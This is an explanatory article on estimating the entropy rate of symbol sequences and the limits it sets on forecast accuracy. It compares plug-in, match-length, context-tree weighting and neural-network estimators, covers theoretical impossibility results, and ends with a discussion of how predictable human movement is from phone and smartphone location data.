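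Xu, Yin and colleagues found that even the correct formula gives large errors for highly random sequences. They left accurate estimation for these sequences as an open problem.

For the random sequence of 1,024 symbols drawn from ten, the average Λ is about 3.3, so the estimate is 10/3.3, or about 3.0 bits, compared with a true rate of 3.32. The error arises because the matches are so short that a difference of a third of a symbol in their average length changes the estimate by about 10%.

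Converting the entropy to an accuracy limit then magnifies the error. When a sequence is almost completely random, entropy barely changes as the probability of the most likely symbol rises, so a small underestimate of entropy leads to a large overestimate of the accuracy limit. In this case, 3.0 bits converts to a limit of about 34%, although no forecaster can be right more than 10% of the time. Mixing logarithm bases would raise the limit to about 64%. Even a record of a million symbols would give a limit of about 27%.

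## How does a forecaster that learns from the record give an estimate, and which estimator errs least?

An analyst can also estimate the entropy rate by forecasting the record one symbol at a time and averaging the log loss. The forecaster starts with no information about the source and learns from the symbols it has seen. Since no forecaster's expected loss can be below the entropy rate, the estimate is too high on average. In published comparisons, these forecasters have usually given the smallest errors.

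### Code length as an estimate

Multiply together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the symbols that occurred. The product, Q, is the probability it gave to the whole record, and its total log loss is −log₂ Q bits. The estimate is

ĥ = −(1/n) log₂ Q(x₁ … xₙ)

If Q is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole record, −log₂ Q is also about the size in bits of the compressed record. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities for the first symbol, and keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that came. It repeats this within the kept part for each later symbol. After n symbols the remaining interval has width Q, and any number inside it identifies the record. If the forecaster gave three symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the width is 1/16, which takes about 4 bits to specify. According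 to *DeepZip* (Goyal, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018), the code is at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ Q, however long the record is.

A compressor can also serve as a forecaster. If it encodes a record in L bits, it implicitly assigns that record a probability of 2^(−L). For any code that can be decoded unambiguously, these probabilities add up to at most 1 across all possible records. Compression and probability forecasting are therefore the same task, and any compressor gives an estimate of the entropy rate.

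The expected code length per symbol can't be below H(X₁, …, Xₙ)/n, which is never below h. This bound holds only if the forecaster hasn't seen the symbols it is forecasting. The plug-in estimator fits its probabilities to the whole record, so its estimate can be too low. The same is true of a neural network trained on the record, unless the analyst adds the bits needed to store the network. Goyal and colleagues deliberately overfitted their networks and included those bits in the code length. On ten million bits from a deterministic source with an entropy rate of zero, one of their networks produced a file of 0.18 megabytes, or 0.14 bits per symbol, and nearly all of that was the stored network.

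### Context-tree weighting

A simple way to learn is to count. If a record so far has a 0s and b 1s, the forecaster gives the next 1 a probability of

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

This estimate starts at 1/2 and never reaches zero, so an unexpected symbol can't make the loss infinite. The forecaster can also keep separate counts for each context, meaning the symbols just before the one to be forecast. It is hard to decide how long the contexts should be, which is the block-length problem again.

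Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published a way around it, context-tree weighting, in 1995. The contexts are suffixes of the past. They can differ in length, but every past must end in exactly one of them. For example, 1, 10 and 00 form such a set. If the latest symbol is 1, nothing earlier matters, but if it is 0, the symbol before it matters too. Each set can be drawn as a tree that branches on the latest symbol, then on the one before it, and so on.

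Instead of choosing one tree, the method averages over all trees up to some depth D, giving larger trees less weight in advance. There are 5 binary trees of depth up to two, 677 of depth up to four and 458,330 of depth up to five, so averaging them one by one soon becomes impossible. (Gao and colleagues put the number at about 2^D, but it grows much faster.) The solution is a recursion. Let Pₑ(s) be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the symbols that followed context s. Then, starting from the longest contexts, where P(s) = Pₑ(s), calculate

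P(s) = ½ Pₑ(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

The first term covers the case where the context s is long enough to predict the next symbol, and the second covers the case where s must be extended by one earlier symbol. At the empty context, P is the average over all the trees, and its negative logarithm is the code length. Each new symbol changes the counts of only D + 1 contexts, so computing time grows in proportion to the length of the record.

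The stretch 010010001010, from the source with no two 1s in a row, can be worked by hand with D = 1. After the first symbol, which is taken as given, there are seven 0s and four 1s. The counting rule without memory needs 12.49 bits to code them. With one symbol of memory, it needs 8.68 bits for the three 0s and four 1s that followed a 0, and 1.87 bits for the four 0s that followed a 1, a total of 10.55. Averaging the probabilities that the two trees give the eleven symbols yields a code length of 11.22 bits, or 1.02 bits per symbol. By the end, the weight on the tree with memory has risen from half to 79%.

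The true entropy rate is 0.667 bits per symbol. These eleven symbols have a surprise of 7 bits under the true probabilities, so the forecaster's other 4.2 bits come from having to learn those probabilities. After four 1s, each followed by a 0, it would still give a fifth 1 about a 15% chance of being followed by another 1.

### How fast the bias shrinks

For a source with |S| contexts, Gao and colleagues give the bound

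0 ≤ bias ≤ |S| log₂(n) / (2n) + (3|S| + 1) / n

The first term is the extra loss from learning one probability per context. After k observations in a context, the estimated probability is still slightly wrong, which adds about 1/(2k) nats to the expected loss on the next symbol, by the same approximation that gave the bias of the plug-in estimator. Summing this from k = 1 to n gives about ½ ln n nats, or ½ log₂ n bits, for each context. The second term is the extra loss from having to find the right tree.

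The exclusive-or source with 5% flips has four contexts, because the next bit's probabilities depend on the latest two bits. With n = 10,000, the first term is 4 × 13.3/20,000 = 0.0027 bits and the second is 0.0013. The estimate is therefore, on average, at most 0.004 bits above the true rate of 0.286.

The bias of match-length estimators is of order 1/log n, and 1/log₂ 10,000 is 0.075. Lengthening the record to a million symbols would reduce the 0.075 by only a third, but the 0.0027 by a factor of 67. For a fair coin and a window of 10,000 tosses, the typical match-length estimate is about 0.09 bits too low, while the context-tree weighting estimate is at most about 0.001 bits too high.

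No code length can do much better than this bound when the probabilities are unknown, according to a result by Jorma Rissanen that Gao and colleagues cite. Other kinds of estimate can do much better. If the analyst already knew that two past bits were enough, the difference form of the plug-in estimator would be only about 0.0003 bits too low on the same 10,000 symbols. Context-tree weighting has about nine times that bias because its early mistakes add to its code length, but the analyst doesn't need to know the length of the memory to use it.

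The bound also shows that the method will struggle when the source's memory is long relative to the record. A source with a memory of ten bits can have 1,024 contexts, which makes the first term alone 0.68 bits for a record of 10,000 symbols. A version of the method without a maximum depth converges to the true rate for every stationary ergodic binary source, but the bound does not apply if the memory is infinite.

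### The 2008 comparison

Gao and colleagues tested the estimators on nine artificial binary sources, using a million bits each time. Six are the independent bits, Markov chains and hidden-state sources from the match-length comparison. The other three imitate a neuron that fires in bursts. Their gaps between 1s are independent, and most are short, averaging 20 steps, but 10% or 20% come from a distribution with a much longer average. The table shows the typical total error (root mean square) as a percentage of the true entropy rate.

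| Source | Plug-in, w = 20 | Match-length, original | Match-length, modified | Context-tree weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits, 2% of them 1s | 0.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Markov chain, memory of 1 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Markov chain, memory of 2 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Markov chain, memory of 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 hidden rates of 1s | 4.4 | 43.5 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
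| 50 hidden rates of 1s | 4.1 | 35.8 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Bursts, long gaps of about 200 | 6.1 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| Bursts, long gaps of about 1,000 | 26.1 | 30.4 | 81.5 | 8.0 |
| Bursts, long gaps of about 2,500 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 85.7 | 4.3 |

Context-tree weighting had the smallest error in every row, tying with the plug-in estimator on independent bits. Its average error was positive for all nine sources, as the theory requires.

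One estimator did beat it on two of the three bursty sources. Gao and colleagues designed this estimator for sources with independent gaps, so it only has to count how often each gap length occurs. Its errors on the three sources were 0.7%, 2.8% and 5.8%. Its advantage came from having the right structure built in, and disappeared on the last source, where a million bits contain only about 4,000 gaps.

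Gao and colleagues also found an exception on short records, where the match-length estimators appeared to do better for the Markov chain with a memory of ten. This is consistent with the chain's large number of contexts.

Two of the study's general conclusions are too broad. It concludes that bias is the main source of error for every estimator. Bias was the main source for both match-length estimators on all nine sequence sources, but context-tree weighting had a standard error larger than its bias on four of them. On the independent bits, for example, its bias was 0.04% and its standard error 0.51%. The study also concludes that match-length estimators often perform about as well as the plug-in estimator. In the table, the modified version did so on the two chains with short memory, but the plug-in estimator did better than both match-length versions on six of the nine sources.

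The plug-in estimator's 10% error on the chain with a memory of ten is more likely due to the slow convergence of the per-symbol form than to undersampling. The paper attributes this error, too, to undersampling, but undersampling makes an estimate too low, and this one was too high.

The results for 50 hidden rates can't show which of the better estimators is most accurate. The true entropy rate has no formula, so Gao and colleagues approximated it from three simulated records. Estimates from single records varied by about 3%. If the three records were of similar length, the approximation could be off by 2%, about the size of the bias they report for context-tree weighting.

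### Removing the cost of learning

Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Truly Bayesian Entropy Estimation*, use the same trees without the code length. They sample many trees, along with probabilities for each context, according to how plausible the record makes them, and calculate each tree's exact entropy rate. The average is the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. Early forecasting mistakes no longer raise the estimate, so it can be too low as well as too high.

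For 1,000 symbols from a three-symbol source with a memory of five, the estimate was 1.5% too low, and for 1,000 from a binary source with a memory of three it was 0.2% too low. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis conclude that their method is the most accurate of the five they compared. Its advantage over context-tree weighting on real data is less certain:

| Estimator | 1,000 steps of a monkey neuron's activity | 2,000 Facebook share price changes |
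|---|---|---|
| Average over trees | −3% | +0.5% |
| Context-tree weighting | +3% | +2.5% |
| Prediction by partial matching (a compressor) | +49% | +15% |
| Match-length | +132% | −8% |
| Plug-in, best block length | −15% | −1% |

The true rates for these data are unknown, so the percentages are differences from the context-tree weighting estimate on a longer record, a reference that favors tree-based methods. For the neuron, the new method's standard deviation was almost half of its estimate, far more than the gap between the first two rows. The plug-in results also use the block lengths that worked best, which an analyst would not know.

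A tree's contexts must be suffixes, so when a symbol depends on an earlier one, the context must also include every symbol in between, even if those have no effect. In one simulated test, each symbol was one of six and depended only on the symbol three places back. Six sets of probabilities describe this source completely, but the tree needs 6³ = 216. With 1,450 symbols, the method gave 91% of the probability to entropy rates near a value 3.8% too high, and the other 9% to rates near the value for a source without memory, which is 20% too high.

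Large alphabets also make estimation harder, because the forecaster must learn 199 probabilities for a context with 200 possible next symbols. For Markov chains with many states, bias-corrected counts are an alternative. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) reports that one such correction beat the uncorrected counts in all four of its tests.

### Neural networks

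A neural network can learn a rule without keeping a separate count for every context. Goyal, Tatwawadi and colleagues tested this in *DZip* (2019) on sources of ten million bits. Each new bit is the exclusive-or of the previous bit and the bit k places before that, with random errors in 10% of the bits. The entropy rate is 0.469 bits whatever the value of k.

| Compressor | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 70 |
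|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (repeated patterns) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| CMIX (thousands of context models, mixed by a network) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NNCP (recurrent network) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DZip (recurrent and other networks) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.01 |

For k = 20, the rule reaches back 21 bits. There are about 2 million possible contexts of that length, so each would appear about five times, often enough to learn something by counting. For k = 30, there are about 2 billion, and hardly any would repeat. DZip came within 0.02 bits of the true rate up to k = 50. It failed at k = 70 because it uses only the last 64 symbols. Its result there is the same as for a fair coin, so a reader couldn't tell from the number alone that it had failed.

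NNCP is also a neural network and failed much sooner, so using a neural network doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Training can also fail unpredictably. In the 2018 tests, one network learned the error-free version of the rule for k = 20, 30 and 50 but not for k = 40, where it needed 1.14 bits per symbol instead of 0.14.

Because these errors raise the estimate, the analyst can run several compressors and keep the lowest result. Choosing the lowest of M results can put the expected total below the true entropy, but by at most log₂ M bits. For eight compressors that is 3 bits, which is negligible in a long record.

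More recent work trains a network on many other sequences, then has it forecast a new one without changing its weights. The analyst doesn't have to count the bits needed to store such a network, provided that the record was not in its training data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) found that large networks trained this way matched the best possible method at forecasting sources with contexts of varying length. *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) showed how a transformer with D + 2 layers can imitate context-tree weighting. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

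*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows both the benefit and the risk of learning the structure of a family of sources. In one family, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently, and the pairing differs from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a forecaster that did not use this structure still lost 0.124 bits per symbol more than one given the true probabilities. The extra loss was 0.038 bits for the ideal forecaster for the family and about 0.040 for a transformer with eight layers. Feder and Urbanke also scrambled the 64 symbols of another family, so that the test source no longer belonged to it. Because the transformer had learned the family's structure as an assumption, its extra loss after 1,024 symbols was 2.31 bits, and theory predicts that a longer record would hardly reduce it.

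A simpler forecaster with the right assumption can be just as effective. In *Computing the entropy rate of a quantized stationary Gaussian process*, Magland (2026) calculated the entropy rates of rounded Gaussian noise and compared them with the sizes of compressed files. With rounding steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, general-purpose compressors produced files 12% to 89% above the entropy rate, while a method that forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones was only 2% to 4% above it.

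Given these later results, context-tree weighting is still a good default for sequences with few symbols and short memory. But it can miss a simple rule that depends on symbols far back in the sequence, even when a suitable network can find it.

### What each error does to the accuracy limit

Code lengths tend to overestimate the entropy rate, so the accuracy limits calculated from them tend to be too low. In the neural-network test, an ideal forecaster is right 90% of the time, but CMIX's estimate of 0.85 bits for k = 30 converts to a limit of 72%. DZip's estimate of 0.48 bits converts to 89.6%, which is also slightly too low.

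Code lengths are therefore safe as upper bounds on entropy but not as a basis for a strict accuracy limit. For the exclusive-or source and 10,000 symbols, the average bias of context-tree weighting lowers the limit only from 95% to 94.9% at worst. But when the source is unknown, the analyst can't calculate the correction for this bias because it depends on the number of contexts.

| Estimator | Error in the entropy rate | What a good estimate requires | Effect on the accuracy limit |
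|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, short blocks | Too high | Memory that fits well inside a block | Too low, so forecasters may beat it |
| Plug-in, long blocks | Too low | A record in which typical blocks recur often | Too high to reach |
| Match-length, original | Too low for all nine sources in the 2008 study; can be too high in short records | A very long record and no extremely long repeats | Usually too high to reach |
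| Match-length, modified | Too high for eight of the nine | A very long record | Usually too low |
| Context-tree weighting | Too high on average | Few contexts compared with the length of the record | Slightly too low, or far too low with many contexts |
| Average over trees | Either | Memory no longer than the maximum depth | Either |
| Neural network or other compressor | Too high on average, sometimes by a lot; can be too low if it has already seen the record | A pattern it can learn, within the stretch of past it sees | Too low, so forecasters may beat it |

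## Can a record establish a limit without assumptions about its source?

A finite record cannot establish a limit on forecast accuracy without an assumption about its source. A successful forecast is enough to show that a sequence is forecastable. But showing that no method can exceed a certain accuracy requires a lower bound on the entropy rate, and any such bound depends on an assumption about the source.

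### The entropy rate and its estimates

Catt's limit on what more complex methods can gain depends on the source's true forecastability, which an analyst can only estimate. Every estimator detects some kinds of regularity and misses others. The plug-in estimator detects patterns that fit inside a block, match-length estimators detect exact repeats, and context-tree weighting detects dependence on the latest symbols.

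Leshem gives an example of a sequence whose regularity such methods miss. It joins all binary strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). A program of a few lines can predict every symbol, but in the long run all blocks of a given length occur equally often, as they do in fair coin tosses. The plug-in estimate therefore tends to 1 bit per symbol for any fixed block length.

### Why the evidence is one-sided

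A short code length is firm evidence of forecastability. If a forecaster chosen in advance averages 0.3 bits per symbol on a binary record, someone could have forecast that record with that loss, whatever produced it. A forecaster rarely gets lucky enough to beat the true probabilities by more than a few bits in total.

A long code length is much weaker evidence, because the compressor may have missed the pattern. This is true even if the code is universal, meaning that it gives a universally consistent estimate. *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) describes ergodic sources with an entropy rate of zero for which a universal code can be orders of magnitude longer than the entropy of the block it encodes.

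Dębowski (2016), in *Consistency of the Plug-In Estimator of the Entropy Rate for Ergodic Processes*, contrasts code lengths, which are upper bounds on entropy, with plug-in estimates, which are lower bounds. But on average, the plug-in estimate is a lower bound only on the entropy of a block, not on the entropy rate, so it can't supply the missing limit.

Even a short code length applies only to the record at hand. Suppose a source alternates between a million 0s and a million fair coin tosses, starting at a random point in this cycle. Its entropy rate is half a bit per symbol, but nearly half of all records of 1,000 symbols contain only 0s and compress to almost nothing.

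### A repeated string of coin tosses

Without assumptions about the source, no estimator can establish a positive lower bound on the entropy rate from a finite record. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin M times and repeats the resulting string forever. Any n consecutive symbols, with n at most M, come from n different tosses, so every possible record of length n has probability 2^(−n). This is also true if the coin is tossed afresh for every symbol, so no test on the record can distinguish the two cases. But in the repeating sequence every symbol equals the one M places earlier, so the entropy rate is zero and a forecaster who knows the string is always right.

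The argument also holds for ergodic sources. The string is chosen only once, so the overall source isn't ergodic, but each fixed string, started at a random point, is itself a stationary ergodic source.

Suppose a method reads n symbols and reports a lower bound on the entropy rate, with a guarantee that the bound is wrong at most 5% of the time for every stationary ergodic source. A source that repeats one string forever has an entropy rate of zero, so any bound above zero is wrong. The method can therefore report a bound above zero at most 5% of the time for each repeated string, and so at most 5% of the time on average over all strings. But averaged over all strings, the records have the same probabilities as those of a fair coin. The method must then report a bound of zero for at least 95% of the records from a fair coin, even though no binary source is harder to forecast.

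The argument also works if the string comes from another source, except that a record may then span the join between two copies. Only about n/M of the records do, and we can make M as large as we like.

One example shows that a short record cannot establish a limit without assumptions about its source. If 00010111 repeats forever from a random starting point, all eight blocks of three symbols are equally likely, but any three symbols determine the fourth. Such strings, called de Bruijn sequences, exist for every block length. So even the exact probabilities of all blocks of up to n symbols give only an upper bound on the entropy rate.

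### Convergence without a rate

The universally consistent estimators converge for a repeated string, but only once the record is long enough to contain repeats. A compressor that stores the first M symbols and then points back to them gives an estimate of about 1 bit per symbol after M symbols, 0.5 after 2M and 0.01 after 100M. Every source has a record length beyond which the estimate stays accurate, but no single length is enough for all sources.

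The entropy rate is unusual in that it can be learned in the limit. According to *On processes which cannot be distinguished by finitary observation*, Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss proved that, among the properties of an ergodic source that reversible recoding leaves unchanged, an observer can learn only continuous functions of entropy from a single endless record.

Several theorems show that this learning has no guaranteed speed. One concerns redundancy, the amount by which a code's expected length exceeds that of the best possible code. For Markov sources of a given order, some codes have a redundancy per symbol that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Shields (1993) proved in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist* that no code has a guaranteed rate for all ergodic sources.

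The sources in that proof have zero entropy, but *Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* (1995) extended the result to sources with entropy arbitrarily close to the maximum. These sources are also well behaved because each results from applying a fixed rule to a sequence of independent draws. For any code and any bound that shrinks to zero, however slowly, as the record grows, one of these sources has redundancy at least as large as the bound at infinitely many record lengths.

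Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001), in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions*, proved the same for every estimator of entropy, whether or not it comes from a code. They used independent draws from an infinite alphabet. Two sources can produce nearly the same data but have very different entropies. For example, suppose one draw in 10,000, on average, gives a rare symbol. If there is only one rare symbol, it adds almost nothing to the entropy. If there are 2^10,000 equally likely ones, they add one bit. About 90% of records of 1,000 draws contain no rare symbol, so the analyst can't tell which case applies. Antos and Kontoyiannis expected dependence between symbols to cause the same difficulty, as it does in the repeated string.

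Under these conditions, estimating entropy is still easier than compressing the data. The plug-in estimate eventually converges to the entropy for every source that meets them, but *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) notes that no single code can approach the entropy for all of these sources.

An analyst has no general rule for deciding, from the record alone, when there is enough data to learn the source. Takahashi (2011), in *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes*, considered estimators that can read any amount of the record before reporting the probability of a block to within a requested error. Takahashi proved that for any countable collection of these estimators, there is an ergodic binary source with zero entropy for which each estimator has zero probability of being accurate in all its reports. This covers every estimator that a computer could run,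 because there are only countably many programs. The theorem concerns the probabilities of blocks rather than the entropy rate itself.

*Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) recounts that Bailey and Ryabko proved no method's next-symbol probabilities converge to the true ones for every ergodic source. Universal codes still reach the entropy rate on average, so a forecaster can have the lowest possible average loss in the long run and yet make bad forecasts from time to time, though ever more rarely.

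### Assumptions that restore a rate

An analyst can calculate a limit if the source is known to have a short memory. For example, if each bit depends on at most the previous five, there are at most 32 contexts. Gao and colleagues give a bound for context-tree weighting, which implies that the estimate from 10,000 symbols is at most 0.031 bits above the record's true surprise per symbol. An estimate of 0.90 bits would therefore mean a true surprise of at least 0.869 bits per symbol.

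Estimating the entropy rate from the record's surprise requires a further assumption, mixing, which means that the influence of the present fades over time. If it fades within a stretch much shorter than the record, the surprise and the entropy rate typically differ by around 0.01 bits for a record of this length. If it fades slowly, the record may show only one of the source's several kinds of behavior, as in the example with a million 0s.

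The result depends heavily on how much memory the analyst allows for. Increasing the memory from five bits to ten raises the allowance from 0.031 to 0.99 bits, and the same 10,000 symbols then establish no useful limit.

Weaker assumptions can also give a convergence rate. *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) allows unlimited memory, but requires that at least one symbol always has some minimum chance of coming next and that the influence of the distant past fades quickly enough. With high probability, the errors in the plug-in block entropies are then below n^(−1/2+ε), for a small ε the analyst chooses. This is close to the best rate in ordinary statistics, but the bound holds only for very short blocks. For binary data with ε = 1/4, the longest permitted block is (log₂ n)/16 symbols, which is a single symbol when n is a million.

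An analyst can't confirm any of these assumptions from the record alone. Suppose a string of at least n fair coin flips is repeated forever. The resulting sequence violates the assumptions, because a long enough stretch of its past determines the next symbol. But its first n symbols are fair coin flips, so it passes any test on them exactly as often as a fair coin does. The analyst has to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the data arose.

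### Pseudorandom numbers

Computers constantly produce sequences that resemble a million coin tosses repeated on a loop. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence by a fixed calculation. For example, the one in the software library Jax encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. If the seed has 256 bits, a million bits of output contain at most 256 bits of entropy, or 0.000256 bits per symbol, and the rate falls toward zero as the output grows.

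A forecaster with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 seeds and discard those that disagree with the record. Soon after the first 256 symbols, usually only one seed would be left, and every later forecast would be right. No real computer could try that many seeds. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the seed's length can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than negligible success. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure in this sense exactly when no such algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

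The entropy rate of such a sequence is a correct but useless limit, because it allows perfect forecasts that nobody can make. The estimators described so far would all give about 1 bit per symbol, which is wrong as an estimate of the entropy rate but accurately describes what real forecasters can achieve.

### Usable information

One response is to measure what real forecasters can achieve. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal forecaster with the best one in a chosen family V. They define

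H_V(Y|X) = lowest expected log loss, in forecasting Y from X, of any forecaster in V

The usable information that X contains about Y is then H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. If V contains every forecaster, these quantities equal Shannon's. Restricting V to a smaller family never lowers the V-entropy. In the exclusive-or source with 5% flips, for example, the V-entropy is 1 bit for forecasters that use only the latest bit and 0.286 bits for those that use the latest two.

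Processing data can increase usable information, although it can never increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These contain as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, if unlimited computing could decrypt them. A reader who can't decrypt them can use almost none of that information, so decryption increases the usable information.

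The main advantage of considering only forecasters in V is that data can support a limit from both sides. If V is small enough, the lowest loss in the sample is close to the lowest expected loss, so a high loss can't result merely from missing a better forecaster in V. Xu and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the error of the estimated usable information. One part grows with the complexity of V, and the other depends on the sample size. If every forecaster gives every outcome a probability of at least 1%, the second part is 0.36 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.036 bits for a million, at 95% confidence.

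The bound applies to examples drawn independently. Successive stretches of one long record are not independent, so an analyst must again assume some form of mixing to apply the bound to a time series.

The greater loss is that the limit no longer covers every method, so a forecaster outside V can beat it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information depends on which relationships the family of models can express and which it favors. The analyst therefore has to choose a class of models, although the entropy rate was originally attractive because it avoided that choice. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an "observer-relative" version of Shannon information.

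Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the choice less arbitrary by limiting computing time instead of the type of model. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected code length of the data

For this best program, the first term is the "epiplexity", which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing time can learn, and the second is the time-bounded entropy. A million bits of output from a secure generator with a 256-bit seed have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits and almost no epiplexity.

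That value comes from a mathematical proof about secure generators, not from data, and the proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved. For real data, Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they train neural networks to obtain upper bounds and approximations. These results again can't rule out a better program within the same time limit.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies these ideas to markets. It derives a ceiling on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk, from the structure that a model with a limited computing budget can find in price data. The ceiling depends on that budget, so a trader with more computing power may have a higher one.

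### Limits for an individual sequence

One can instead drop the random source, treat the record as a fixed sequence of symbols, and find how well the best forecaster from a restricted class could have done on it. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) surveys this approach alongside the probabilistic one. The traditional class is finite-state forecasters, whose memory is always in one of s states.

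Merhav (2026), in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*, gave the first version of Fano's inequality for this setting. A decoder tries to reconstruct one sequence from another, such as a noisy copy. It works through blocks of m symbols and carries one of s states from each block to the next. If e is the share of symbols it gets wrong and C the number of possible symbols, then

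H(e) + e log₂(C − 1) ≥ Ĥ − (log₂ s)/m

Here Ĥ is the plug-in entropy per symbol of the first sequence's blocks, given the matching blocks of the second. The inequality holds for every pair of sequences, not just on average.

The inequality doesn't apply directly to forecasting. A forecaster's second sequence is the first one delayed by a symbol, so a decoder that reads a whole block would see almost all the symbols before guessing them, and Ĥ would be close to zero. But nearly the same proof works for a forecaster that remembers everything so far in the current block, plus one of s states from earlier blocks. Anyone who knows that state and the forecaster's errors can reconstruct the block symbol by symbol, so the entropy of the block is at most the entropy of the errors plus log₂ s bits. The same inequality follows, with Ĥ now the ordinary plug-in entropy per symbol of the record's non-overlapping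 blocks.

For a million fair coin tosses and blocks of 14, Ĥ is about 0.988 bits per toss. For a forecaster with 16 states, the correction is 4/14 = 0.286 bits, which leaves 0.702. Such a forecaster can have been right at most 81% of the time, even if someone chose it after seeing the whole record. This limit needs no assumption about the source because it concerns only those million tosses, so it doesn't apply to the next million. It also disappears if the forecaster has enough memory, since 2^14 states make the correction a full bit.

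Leshem describes sequences on which every finite-state forecaster is wrong half the time, while a more powerful forecaster is always right. The more powerful forecaster is primitive recursive, which roughly means that it is a program that fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before starting it. Leshem also constructs a forecaster whose average error on any binary sequence is, in the long run, no higher than that of any primitive-recursive forecaster.

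No computable forecaster can do as well as every other one on every sequence. For any given forecaster, we can build a binary sequence in which the next symbol is always the one it assigned the lower probability. The forecaster does no better than a coin toss on this sequence, but another program can predict it perfectly by running the forecaster and choosing the opposite symbol.

A limit for all computable forecasters would need a different measure, the record's Kolmogorov complexity, or the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a short program forecasts an n-bit record with an error rate e below 1/2, then that program and a list of its errors reproduce the record in about nH(e) bits. High complexity would therefore limit how accurately any short program could forecast the record. A short program that outputs a long record proves that the record is simple, but Gregory Chaitin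 proved in 1974 that any given formal system has a constant above which it can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any specific string. According to Finzi and colleagues, this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits.

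## How predictable are people's movements?

According to a well-known 2010 estimate, forecasts of a phone user's location in the next hour can be right at most about 93% of the time. That limit is high mostly because people often stay where they are. For forecasts of where someone will go next, the limit falls to about 70%, and simple models are right only about 40% of the time. Some forecasting models have beaten the limits that researchers calculated for their data, so the calculated limits can be too low.

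### The 2010 phone study

The study used three months of billing records from a mobile phone company. Each time a customer used the phone, the company recorded the nearest tower, which located the customer to within about 3 square kilometers. From about 10 million customers, the researchers chose 50,000 who had visited more than two tower areas and averaged at least one call every two hours. They turned each customer's records into a sequence of towers, one per hour.

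People make calls in bursts, so a typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours in these sequences. The researchers measured how the estimated entropy changed with the share of missing hours and extrapolated to a record with none missing. They tested this on 100 users with complete hourly records and found that it worked well when fewer than 80% of the hours were missing. They therefore dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps, which left 45,000.

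For each user they compared three entropies and converted each one to an accuracy limit:

| Entropy | What it takes into account | Typical value | Typical accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the number of places | 6 bits | Near 0% |
| Uncorrelated | How often the user is at each place | Varies widely | About 30% |
| Entropy rate | The order of visits as well | 0.8 bits | 93% |

Six bits is the uncertainty of choosing among 64 equally likely towers, while 0.8 bits is less than the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The large gap between the last two rows means much of the regularity is in the order of visits. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues describes this regularity as the basic source of the high limit.

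The researchers were most surprised by how little the limit varied. No user had a limit below 80%. Among people whose movements typically extended more than 10 kilometers from their center, the limit stayed near 93% however far they traveled. Age and gender made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested a simple rule that guesses the tower each user is seen at most often in that hour of the week. It was right about 70% of the time, rising to 90% at night and dipping around lunchtime and the evening commute. They treated the 70% as a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, but they chose the most frequent towers from the same data they scored the rule on, which can inflate the score. With 13 weeks of data and 70% of the hours missing, a typical user has only about four observations for each hour of the week. If a user were equally likely to be at either of two towers, the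 rule would score 69% on average with four observations, although no forecaster could expect to be right more than half the time.

### Staying put

In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) argued that the 2010 study had mixed the question of how long someone will stay with the question of where they will go next. They used data from the Copenhagen Networks Study, which gave smartphones to about 1,000 students. The locations of 604 of these students were known at least half of the time.

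With hourly steps and 1.7-kilometer map squares, similar to the 2010 study's scale, the average accuracy limit was 95.5%. But always guessing that the student would stay in the same square was right 88.3% of the time. To reach the limit without ever predicting a move when the student stayed put, a forecaster would have to predict both the time and the destination of about 62% of the moves.

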